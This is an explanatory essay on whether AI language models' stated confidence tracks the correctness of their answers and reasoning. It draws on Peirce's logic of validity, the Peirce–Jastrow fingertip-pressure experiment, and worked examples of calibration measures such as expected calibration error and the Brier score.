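# Whether AI models' expressed confidence tracks the correctness of their reasoning

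## What a model's confidence is, and what it can be right about

A language model, such as those used by ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Its replies usually include some sign of how certain the answer is, such as a figure like "90%", a word like "probably", or just a firm tone. These signs are called expressed confidence. People often act on a model's answer before anyone has checked it, and Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that a confidence score could help them decide where to focus their checking.

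Does a model's expressed confidence reliably indicate whether its answer is right? Can a reader also learn anything from it about the reasoning behind the answer, given that a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps?

### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Nearly all the probability may fall on "Celsius" after "water boils at 100 degrees", but it will spread over many words after "my favourite colour is". The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

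Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next in a vast collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months. Developers then refine the model for use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on tasks in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and training favours whatever text ended in a correct result.

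Each kind of training affects confidence differently. Pre-training favours probabilities that match how often a continuation occurs in real text. Training on human feedback favours responses that raters like, and raters may like an assured tone. Training that checks only the final answer rewards sound reasoning and flawed reasoning equally when both reach the right answer.

Many current models write at length before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long trace. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace gave the wrong answer, "sugar cube", with no sign of doubt. It explained each line and added that the answer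 "fits the riddles nicely". A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, gave reasons against the first two, and settled on the correct answer, the coffee bean.

A trace is ordinary generated text. The developer's blog post *what is reasoning* explains that in GPT-OSS, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run, a special marker opens the trace. A small program then sends everything after the marker into a separate stream until the answer begins. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the link between the two is often weak.

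### The forms of confidence

The plainest form is verbalized confidence, a number or grade of certainty that the model writes as text. Models seldom give it unless asked, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a researcher's advice that everyday users should ask for it when the question matters. The wording of the request affects the number. Meyer and colleagues took two models' existing answers to 99 trivia questions and asked again, in different words, for the probability that each answer was correct. The new wording alone moved the stated probability across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

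Hedging is closer to the way people talk. A hedge can apply to one claim among many, whereas a single number covers the whole reply. In an example from *MetaFaith* (2025), "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", only the birth year is hedged. But words are vague, so researchers must turn them into numbers before comparing them with anything. Gani and colleagues had another language model rate how decisive each step of a trace sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, then compared its ratings with those of human readers.

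A third source of evidence is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote. It can be obtained without asking the model anything further. For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities must be combined, and *I-CALM* (2026) warns that the result depends on the rule used to combine them and can shift with the answer's phrasing and length. For example, a model may put almost all its probability on one date but split it between "1961" and "in 1961".

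Researchers can also apply token probability to the confidence report itself. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model reports its confidence as a digit *d* from 0 to 9, each digit standing for a band one tenth wide. The measure takes the midpoint of each band and weights it by the probability *P(d)* of that digit:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

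Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3. It will most often write "9", which stands for 0.95, but the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83, so the written number leaves out some of the doubt. The model can't look up the weighted average either. As the forum post *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* explains, a model has no access to its own token probabilities, though it may have access to some internal signal correlated with them.

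Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires no access to the model's internals, only asking the same question several times and counting how many answers match. But a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three further answers to each of their trivia questions. All three repeated the original mistake in four of the nine questions DeepSeek Flash had got wrong, and in two of the eight Claude Sonnet 5 had got wrong. The numbers are small, but they show that answers can agree because they share a misconception.

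Finally, a model may decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. This signal is crude because it has only two values, and abstaining also withholds guesses that would have been right. Abstention seems to draw on the same sources as the finer signals. In a test of four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that token probability and verbalized confidence each helped predict abstention, even after controlling for the other.

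Measurements by Gani and colleagues suggest that these signals do not all reflect a single inner quantity. They ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B on MuSR, a collection of multi-step reasoning problems, and estimated its confidence in the steps of each trace in several ways. Average confidence was 0.67 from token probabilities, 0.74 from a method that also uses the model's internal activations, and 0.81 from agreement between resampled steps. The wording of the same traces scored 0.54 for decisiveness, and 65% of the final answers were right. These scales are not strictly comparable, because each method converts its raw signal to a number differently. Still, a statement that a model "is confident" means little unless the reader knows which signal it refers to.

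Most users have to judge a model's certainty from its words, because they see only some of the other evidence. A chat window shows hedges, tone and refusals, and a number if the user requests one. Anyone can test agreement by asking the question again in fresh conversations, though few people will. Chat windows don't show token probabilities, and sometimes even programmers can't get them. In documentation from July 2025, Microsoft listed them among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support. Companies also restrict access to the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users of its o3 and o4-mini models get only a summary of the trace, and Anthropic returns Claude's trace to programmers in encrypted form.

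### What a confidence report can be about

If a model ends its reply with "I am 95% confident", this most naturally means that its final answer is probably correct. What a confidence figure estimates depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates the model's chance of solving the problem at all, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that the answer it reached is right. A model could sensibly give a low figure at the start and a high one at the end.

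A reader may also take the 95% as a judgement on whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises or, where the inference is uncertain, if inferences of that kind generally lead from truth to truth. A single number is poorly suited to this judgement. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that a trace often contains one unreliable step among many reliable ones, and that a score for the whole trace cannot show which step it was. They therefore also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty at the doubtful step.

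A model's expressed confidence can also be read more modestly, as a report about the model alone. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They consider this goal feasible in principle because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas a report about the truth also depends on the world. But an honest report of this kind can accompany a false answer. When DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer four times in a row, "I am confident" would have been accurate in this sense but would have misled anyone who wanted the fact.

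### A right answer from invalid steps

A correct answer can come from invalid reasoning. Suppose someone simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because the 6 in 16 stands for six units, the 6 in 64 stands for six tens, and neither is a factor that can be cancelled. The same method applied to 16/65 gives 1/5, which is wrong.

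Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which cancelling the shared digit gives the right value: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such two-digit fractions in which the numerator's last digit equals the denominator's first and no digit is zero, so the trick works for about 1% of them. That low rate makes the inference invalid, and getting the right value for 16/64 doesn't make it valid. Feeling certain wouldn't either, if the philosopher C. S. Peirce is right that an inference is valid or invalid whatever the reasoner feels about it.

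The table supposes that a model reports 95% confidence in each of four cases.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps valid** | 16/64: divide above and below by 16, get 1/4. The report fits the answer and the steps. | 16/64 miscopied as 16/46: divide above and below by 2, get 8/23. The report misjudges the answer, though the steps are sound. |
| **Steps invalid** | 16/64: strike out the sixes, get 1/4. The report fits the answer and misjudges the steps. | 16/65: strike out the sixes, get 1/5. The report misjudges both. |

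The miscopied fraction belongs in the top row because reasoning is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, even if a premise and the conclusion are false. The struck-out sixes are the troublesome case, since the answer matches the key and so doesn't reveal the error. A reader who trusts the method because of the 95% will get the next fraction wrong.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes mathematical solutions in which a language model's broken derivation suddenly jumps to the correct result. To find out why, the researchers made models give only a final answer and looked for the correct one among the most probable candidates. The correct answer appeared often enough, especially for problems with a sudden jump, to suggest that the models had partly memorized the answers during pre-training.

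How often correct answers come from flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models and judged the reasoning flawed in 50% to 69% of the correct answers. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the figures depend on the paper's own quality score and its cut-off of 0.8. *GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text. Among traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Some of those traces corrected themselves, and others used a true fact from memory that was not in the text, so the figure is not a rate of invalid arguments.

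Most studies of confidence compare a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its final answer, without checking the reasoning steps. They usually measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. This only requires marking each answer right or wrong, which a program can often do. Guo and colleagues, for instance, mainly compare the last line of each reply with the reference answer. But when Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, the measured accuracy of DeepSeek Flash rose from 86% to 91%, mainly because the automatic comparison had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

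Reasoning steps are much harder to mark than final answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) explains that labeling single steps requires human annotators or another model trained for the job. The study had neither, so it used the correctness of the final answer instead and acknowledged that this doesn't always match the correctness of early steps. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, two automatic checks together caught fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. A study that marks only final answers will count the 95% confidence reported for the struck-out sixes as a success.

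## Peirce on validity and the feeling of validity

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right value, 1/4, but it is bad reasoning, however sure the reasoner feels. Explaining why requires an account of validity that depends on neither the answer nor the reasoner's certainty. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave one in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the first of six papers on the logic of science that he wrote for *Popular Science Monthly*. Peirce worked mostly as a scientist, in astronomy, geodesy and chemistry.

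### Validity as a question of fact

Peirce holds that the purpose of reasoning is to find out something we do not know from what we already know. He therefore counts reasoning as good if and only if it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. Whether an inference is valid depends on how the facts are related. It is valid when the facts in the premises are so connected to the fact in the conclusion that if the premises are true, the conclusion is too.

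Peirce then argues that an impulse to accept the conclusion doesn't make an inference good. People often feel this impulse once they accept the premises, and they may take it as the mark of a good argument. But the conclusion would be just as true or false if they felt no impulse to accept it, or if they couldn't resist it.

Someone who thought that reasoning aimed at peace of mind could reject the argument by rejecting its starting point. Peirce comes close to that view later in the essay, where he holds that inquiry ends when doubt ends and that a firm belief satisfies us entirely whether it is true or false. This is compatible with his argument, because it concerns what makes people stop inquiring rather than what makes an inference good.

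Striking out the sixes gives a true conclusion, but one true conclusion can't show whether the method was sound or lucky. Peirce therefore judges the habit of mind behind the inference, meaning whatever leads a person to draw this conclusion from these premises rather than some other. A habit is good if it produces true conclusions from true premises in general. An inference is valid if it comes from a good habit, whether or not its own conclusion is true. Peirce calls the habit, once put into words, a guiding principle.

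In his example, someone sees a spinning copper disc come quickly to rest between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disc will do the same. The guiding principle is that all pieces of copper behave alike, which Peirce says is much safer to assume of copper than of brass. He doesn't say why, but brass is an alloy whose make-up varies from piece to piece, so the inference about brass would be worse even if a person felt equally sure about both metals. Likewise, the guiding principle behind the struck-out sixes is that removing a shared digit leaves a fraction's value unchanged, which holds for only four of the 360 fractions counted earlier.

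Peirce's account lacks a rule for deciding which habit produced an inference. Someone who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 could be following the rule "strike out any shared digit", which usually fails, or "strike out the sixes in 16/64", which never does. Peirce would presumably answer that the habit that counts is the one actually at work, and that we could identify it by seeing what the person did with 16/65. An observer might have to watch the person handle further cases, because the person's own explanation could be mistaken. In an 1898 lecture discussed in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, Peirce said that the reasons people give for their actions are often "excuses which unconscious instinct invents". A model's reasoning trace raises the same difficulty, since it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

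### From "is" to "would generally be"

Peirce worded his definition of validity in two ways. In 1877 he asked whether the facts are so related that "if A is B is", meaning that if A is the case, so is B. In a revised text, which also circulates under the 1877 date, he asked whether they are so related that "if A were B would generally be".

The word "generally" allows an inference to be valid even if it is only probable. Suppose a doctor infers an infection from a positive test, and 95 of every 100 patients who test positive have the infection. Read strictly, the first wording makes the inference invalid for all 100 patients because its conclusion is false for five of them. The inference is valid under the revised wording, even for those five, because its conclusion is usually true.

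Changing "is" to "were" and "would" excludes coincidence. In one sense, it is true that if the moon has no air, then seven is a prime number, because both parts are true. But nobody could learn anything about seven by studying the moon. The revised wording requires a connection that would also hold in cases that have not come up.

The revision brought the definition into line with the rest of the essay. In the passage on habits, which is the same in both texts, Peirce already judged a habit by whether it produces true conclusions in general. He also explicitly allowed for exceptions in the third paper of the series, published in March 1878. He wrote that a demonstrative argument always leads from true premises to a true conclusion, while a probable argument does so for the most part. He defined the probability of a kind of argument as the proportion of cases in which it "carries truth with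 it".

Peirce himself raised a problem with this definition. A single argument either succeeds or fails, so taken alone it has no probability. He imagined a man who must draw one card, either from a pack of 25 red cards and one black or from a pack of 25 black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but he will draw only once, so the odds over many draws seem to give him no reason to choose it. Peirce concluded that the man can choose logically only if he cares about an unlimited community of people who might face such a choice.

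Peirce's difficulty with a single card draw also applies to stated confidence. If a person or a model is 95% sure of one answer, the outcome can't show whether 95% was the right figure. A reader can check the figure only by looking at other answers of the same kind as well, and must first decide what counts as the same kind.

### How strong a belief ought to feel

A month later, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), Peirce took up the strength of belief and contrasted two views of probability. On the view he favoured, a probability is a fact about how often something happens. On the other, it is the degree of belief that a proposition deserves. He made the best case he could for the second view before criticizing it.

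The case uses odds, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable cases, or p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Suppose one rule for answering yes-or-no questions is right 81 times in 100, and an independent rule is right 93 times in 100. When the two rules give the same answer, the odds that it is right are the product of their separate odds:

81/19 × 93/7 ≈ 56.6

This corresponds to a probability of about 98%. But Peirce thought that strengths of belief should add. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion ought to produce a belief as strong as the two separate beliefs together. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so he made the proper strength of belief the logarithm of the odds:

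strength of belief = log (p/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, the two rules warrant beliefs of strength 0.63 and 1.12, which add up to 1.75, the logarithm of 56.6. At even odds the logarithm is zero, so we should not lean either way. Below even odds it is negative, which represents belief in the contrary. The logarithm grows without limit as p approaches 1, which Peirce thought fitting because people can never reach absolute certainty.

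The formula gives the strength a feeling ought to have for known odds. We can use it to work out the odds from a feeling only if the feeling already has the right strength.

Peirce then argued that the formula fails even as a rule for feelings. Someone takes a bean from a large bag and hides it unseen. To judge its colour, a second person draws other beans one at a time, putting each back. If the first 20 are all black, the second person has good reason to think the hidden bean is black. Suppose further draws bring the totals to 1,010 black and 990 white. The hidden bean is now about equally likely to be either colour. But if the formula counts each black bean as one argument for black and each white bean as one against, black still leads by 20, so the belief should be as strong as before.

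Peirce proposed describing a state of belief with two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it, because a single confidence figure leaves out how much is known. Two people may both put the chance of drawing black at 50%, one after two draws and the other after a thousand, but only the person who has seen a thousand can safely rely on that figure over a long series of bets.

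### The pressure experiment

Some years later, Peirce had measurements to compare with his formula. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), he and Joseph Jastrow reported thousands of judgments about pressure on a fingertip. Jastrow was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, where Peirce taught logic. They wanted to test a claim by Gustav Fechner, the German founder of the experimental measurement of sensation. Fechner held that two sensations become indistinguishable when the difference between their causes falls below a certain threshold. Below that threshold, people should be wrong as often as right. Peirce and Jastrow expected them to be right more often than wrong, however small the difference.

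The two men took turns as subject. The subject sat behind a screen with a fingertip against the beam of an adapted post-office scale. The pan held a kilogram, and the beam pressed on the finger with a quarter of the total weight in the pan. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with the small weight in place, removed it and put it back. The subject had to say which had happened. Shuffled playing cards decided the order, so the subject couldn't benefit from guessing what the operator would choose.

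The subject rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no preference, so that it "seemed nonsensical to answer". A 1 meant a distinct leaning, a 2 a little confidence, and a 3 as much confidence as anyone would have about such sensations. The table gives the number of right answers at each rating.

| Confidence mark | Peirce, differences of 15, 30 and 60 g | Jastrow, differences of 15, 30 and 60 g | Jastrow, differences of 5, 10 and 20 g |
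|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 of 35 (97%) | 60 of 62 (97%) | none given |
| 2 | 92 of 102 (90%) | 184 of 196 (94%) | none given |
| 1 | 231 of 282 (82%) | 497 of 594 (84%) | 99 of 115 (86%) |
| 0 | 436 of 706 (62%) | 783 of 1,123 (70%) | 1,038 of 1,560 (67%) |
| All answers | 793 of 1,125 (70%) | 1,524 of 1,975 (77%) | 1,137 of 1,675 (68%) |

In every column, higher confidence marks go with a larger share of right answers. Even at the lowest mark, when Peirce felt that he had nothing to go on, he was right 436 times out of 706. Pure guessing would have given about 353 right answers, and chance would almost never produce so large a surplus.

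Peirce and Jastrow summed up the relation in a formula:

m = c log (p/(1 − p))

Here m is the average confidence mark, p is the probability that the answer is right, and c is a constant that depends on how the subject uses the scale. If a subject is right three times in four at one weight difference and nine times in ten at another, the odds rise from 3 to 9. Since log 9 is twice log 3, the average mark should double. In 1878 Peirce had used the logarithm of the odds to say how strong a belief ought to be, and in 1885 he and Jastrow used it to describe how confident they had been.

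Peirce and Jastrow compared the formula with average marks at each weight difference, but it can also be tested on the counts in the table. For Peirce, the odds of being right at marks 0, 1, 2 and 3 were about 1.6, 4.5, 9.2 and 34 to 1. For Jastrow with the heavier weights, they were about 2.3, 5.1, 15 and 30 to 1. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds by between two and four, which roughly fits a logarithm, although the figures at mark 3 rest on only one or two errors each. The formula fits less well at mark 0, where it gives even odds. Peirce and Jastrow explained that a 0 meant only that the subject had noticed no preference when attending as closely as he conveniently could. On this reading, a faint sensation affected the subject's answer without his noticing it.

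At any given confidence mark, Jastrow was more likely to be right when the difference in weight was larger, so equal confidence didn't mean equal accuracy. His use of the scale also shifted. When he moved to the lighter weights, the share of his answers marked 0 rose from 57% to 93%. The harder comparisons account for some of the change, but Peirce and Jastrow reported that his judgment had improved, and they attributed his loss of confidence to no longer having the 60-gram difference fresh in his memory.

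Peirce and Jastrow were the only subjects in their own experiment. Jastrow began unconsciously keeping track of how many trials of each kind had come up and answering accordingly. Because each set contained almost equal numbers of the two kinds, this habit could have helped him answer correctly without feeling any difference, and it may account for some of his success at mark 0.

Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, rebuilt the scale and recorded 600 trials, 300 with each of them as subject. They were also right more often when they gave higher confidence marks, and they did better than chance when they thought they were guessing. Two of the answers they felt very confident about were wrong. They didn't test whether their accuracy at the smallest weight difference was statistically distinguishable from chance, because they had only 200 trials at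 each weight.

Even if people's confidence rises with their accuracy, they may not be estimating their chance of being right. Xue (2024) compared two types of mathematical model of human confidence ratings in three experiments on perception. In one type, confidence reflects the probability of being correct, while in the other, people set cut-offs directly on the strength of the sensory evidence. The second type performed better in all three experiments. Ratings based on the strength of evidence could rise with accuracy in some conditions but not in others where equally strong evidence is less reliable.

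### How the feeling can indicate validity

The experiment concerned sensations, so it can't show whether people sense the validity of an argument. But it illustrates a possibility that the 1877 essay leaves open, which is that a feeling of conviction might indicate that an inference is valid without making it valid, just as a smoke alarm's noise can be a good sign of fire without being part of the fire.

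Peirce accepts some connection between validity and the feeling of validity. He writes that we "generally reason correctly by nature", but he calls this an accident, since the facts would be the same if we did not. He suggests that natural selection may have favoured logical thinking in practical matters, where it is useful. On other subjects, pleasing and encouraging visions may do an animal more good than true ones. He thinks most people are more hopeful than logic justifies, especially where experience does not check their hopes. If this conjecture, which he offers without measurements, is right, conviction should be a better guide in familiar work with quick feedback than in an unfamiliar field.

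Peirce also calls the feeling of believing a more or less sure sign that we have a habit which will determine our actions, and having such a habit is different from reasoning validly. In drafts from 1872 and 1873, published as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*, he listed three marks of belief: a feeling about a proposition, a disposition to be satisfied with it, and an impulse to act on it. Action can reveal how strong a belief is. For example, a man will pay less for an insurance policy if he thinks the company might default than if he is sure it will pay its claims.

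A strong feeling that an inference is valid may be good evidence that the reasoner has a habit of making such inferences, but poor evidence that the habit leads to truth. Someone who confidently strikes out the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but will probably do the same with 16/65 and get the wrong one, 1/5.

In writings of 1902 and 1903, Peirce turned his argument against logicians who rested logic on a feeling of necessity, among them the German Christoph Sigwart. Poggiani's *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs* quotes a related passage in which Peirce attacks the idea that a proposition must be true if we can't conceive of its being false. He argued that our powers of imagination change, and that a small hint may let us imagine what we couldn't before, however hard we tried. His example was the principle that a whole is greater than any of its parts. The even numbers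 are only a part of the whole numbers, but doubling pairs each whole number with its own even number and leaves none out, so the two collections are equally large when counted this way.

One such case refutes the claim that a feeling of necessity guarantees truth. But it doesn't show how often the feeling misleads, and a sign that failed once in a thousand times would still be very reliable.

### Objections to Peirce's claim

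A logician on Sigwart's side could ask how anyone can find out that an inference is valid. We would have to reason about it, and at some point accept our own reasoning because it seemed sound to us.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) illustrates the difficulty. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then needs it to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

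Peirce can answer the Tortoise because, for him, a guiding principle describes a habit. A person with the habit goes straight from A and B to Z without having to agree to C first. Achilles never reaches Z because he keeps adding the principle to the premises.

This explains how people can draw an inference at all, but anyone checking the habit must still use other habits. Peirce accepted this, writing in a 1905 passage quoted by Poggiani that we can criticize our criticism, and that ideally the sequence has no definite limit. But nobody can complete an endless series of efforts, so in practice criticism stops at beliefs and inferences we do not doubt. As Poggiani reads him, Peirce thought it pointless to question what all reasoning takes for granted, but did not conclude that it must be true.

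The objection establishes that every check relies on something unchecked, but relying on something doesn't make it sound. Some checks also require much less trust than others. Anyone who works out all 360 fractions will find that cancelling shared digits usually fails, even if the method looks reasonable to them. Formal proof checking reduces the need for trust further by having a program test every step against fixed rules.

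Another objection is that even if an inference can be valid without anyone being aware of it, a person needs some awareness to be justified in accepting the conclusion. Someone who follows a good habit of inference without noticing it has a true belief but can't give a reason for it. Philosophers disagree about whether justification requires a reason the person can state or only a reliable way of reaching the truth.

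In the pressure experiment, for example, Peirce could give no reason for the answers he marked 0, but 62% of them were right. He was already entitled to lean towards those answers if reliability is enough, but if he needed a reason, he had none until he counted his results. The count gave him an ordinary reason that anyone could check, without making him feel surer of any single answer.

Poggiani goes further and suggests that awareness sometimes matters to validity itself. In his example, a person sees that the ground is wet and infers that it has rained. He thinks the validity of this inference seems to depend on at least a vague grasp of some general principle, such as that every event must have a cause. On Peirce's 1877 account, it depends on how often wet ground is due to rain. On a street full of garden sprinklers, a person with a perfect grasp of causation could still be wrong most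 days. Poggiani may be right that grasping the principle makes the inference more fully the person's own, but it does not make the conclusion true more often.

Peirce's later definition of reasoning might seem to retreat from his 1877 claim. In 1905 he wrote that the word "reasoning" ought to cover only what is "reasonable, deliberate, self-controlled". In a 1903 Harvard lecture he had held that every rational inference involves approving the whole class of arguments it belongs to. He used the term "acritical inference" for cases where we are aware that one belief led to another but not of any general principle behind it. He used "associational suggestion" for cases where we are unaware even that one belief led to the other.

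These distinctions concern how much control people have over their thinking and don't determine whether an inference is valid. Someone who deliberately approves the rule of striking out shared digits is reasoning in Peirce's 1905 sense, but reasoning badly. Poggiani likewise reads Peirce as questioning the idea that more controlled inferences are more valid. Deliberate approval is still useful, because people who know which principle they are following can test it on other cases and give it up if it fails.

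### A report of confidence as evidence

Peirce's argument applies to any person or system that reports confidence, including a language model. Whether the model feels confident when it reports "95%" doesn't matter, because even a real feeling of confidence would not make its reasoning valid. The figure's value as evidence depends on how often it appears with right answers and how often with wrong ones.

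Peirce's own confidence marks show how to measure whether confidence tracks correctness. He gave a 2 or a 3 to 16% of his right answers (126 of 793) and 3% of his wrong ones (11 of 332), so he was almost five times as likely to report such confidence when he was right. The odds that an answer was right were about 2.4 to 1 overall and about 11.5 to 1 for answers he marked 2 or 3. If he had given these marks equally often to right and wrong answers, they would have been no evidence that an answer was right, however sincere he was, and nobody could have discovered this from the marks alone.

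These figures hold for one man judging certain pressures on his fingertip. Jastrow made more errors at the same confidence mark when the weights were closer together, so his overall record would have led a reader to trust him too much on the finest comparisons. A language model's confidence also has to be judged by that model's record on the same kind of question.

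## How the match between confidence and correctness is measured

Researchers ask a model many questions, note its stated confidence in each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Average 88% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Researchers use several measures because a model's percentages can be trustworthy but of little help in finding the 30 wrong answers, or the reverse.

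### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals the confidence:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

A model is calibrated if, whenever it states confidence c, the probability that its answer is right is also c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

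A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, one point is at 95% confidence and 75% correct, and the other is at 60% confidence and 50% correct. Both lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, which is 80 for one and 20 for the other, so researchers often add a chart of the number of answers at each confidence level.

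A model may use many different percentages, with only one or two answers at each. Researchers therefore group answers into bins, or ranges of confidence such as 90% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct.

### Averaging the gaps

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

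ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf_b is its average confidence. The vertical bars remove any minus sign. For the example:

ECE = 0.8 × |0.75 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.18

ECE uses only the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, not its sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example this is 0.88 − 0.70 = +0.18, the same as the ECE, because the model is overconfident at both levels. If all 20 answers at 60% had been right, the signed gap would have fallen to 0.08 while the ECE rose to 0.24, because underconfidence at one level would have partly offset overconfidence at the other.

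Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √(Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)²)

In the example, the RMS error is √(0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.10²) = √0.034, or about 0.184. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. A model that is 10 points too confident on every answer has the same ECE, 0.10, as one that is 50 points too confident on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest, but their RMS errors are 0.10 and 0.22. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer squared gaps because extremely poor calibration tends to do more harm. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a widely used test of very hard questions, reports RMS error, so its figures are not directly comparable with an ECE from another paper.

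### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950. It needs no bins. It takes the difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, 361 times as much. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total for the example is 23.4, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.234. The 20 wrong answers at 95% account for more than three quarters of the total.

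The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right, and c the stated confidence. The proof takes three lines:

Expected score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= c² − 2pc + p

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the stated confidence c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

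The Brier score has to square the difference between confidence and outcome, because an unsquared penalty would favour false certainty. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% would give an average unsquared penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% would give only 0.30. With squaring, the average penalty is lowest at 70%, so researchers who reward models for accurate confidence during training often use the Brier score.

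In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the square of the RMS error. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level lies from the overall accuracy, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy a, and equals a(1 − a). For the example:

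- reliability = 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.034
- resolution = 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.70)² = 0.010
- uncertainty = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210

These give 0.034 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.234. The sum is exact when all the answers in each bin have the same stated confidence, and approximate otherwise.

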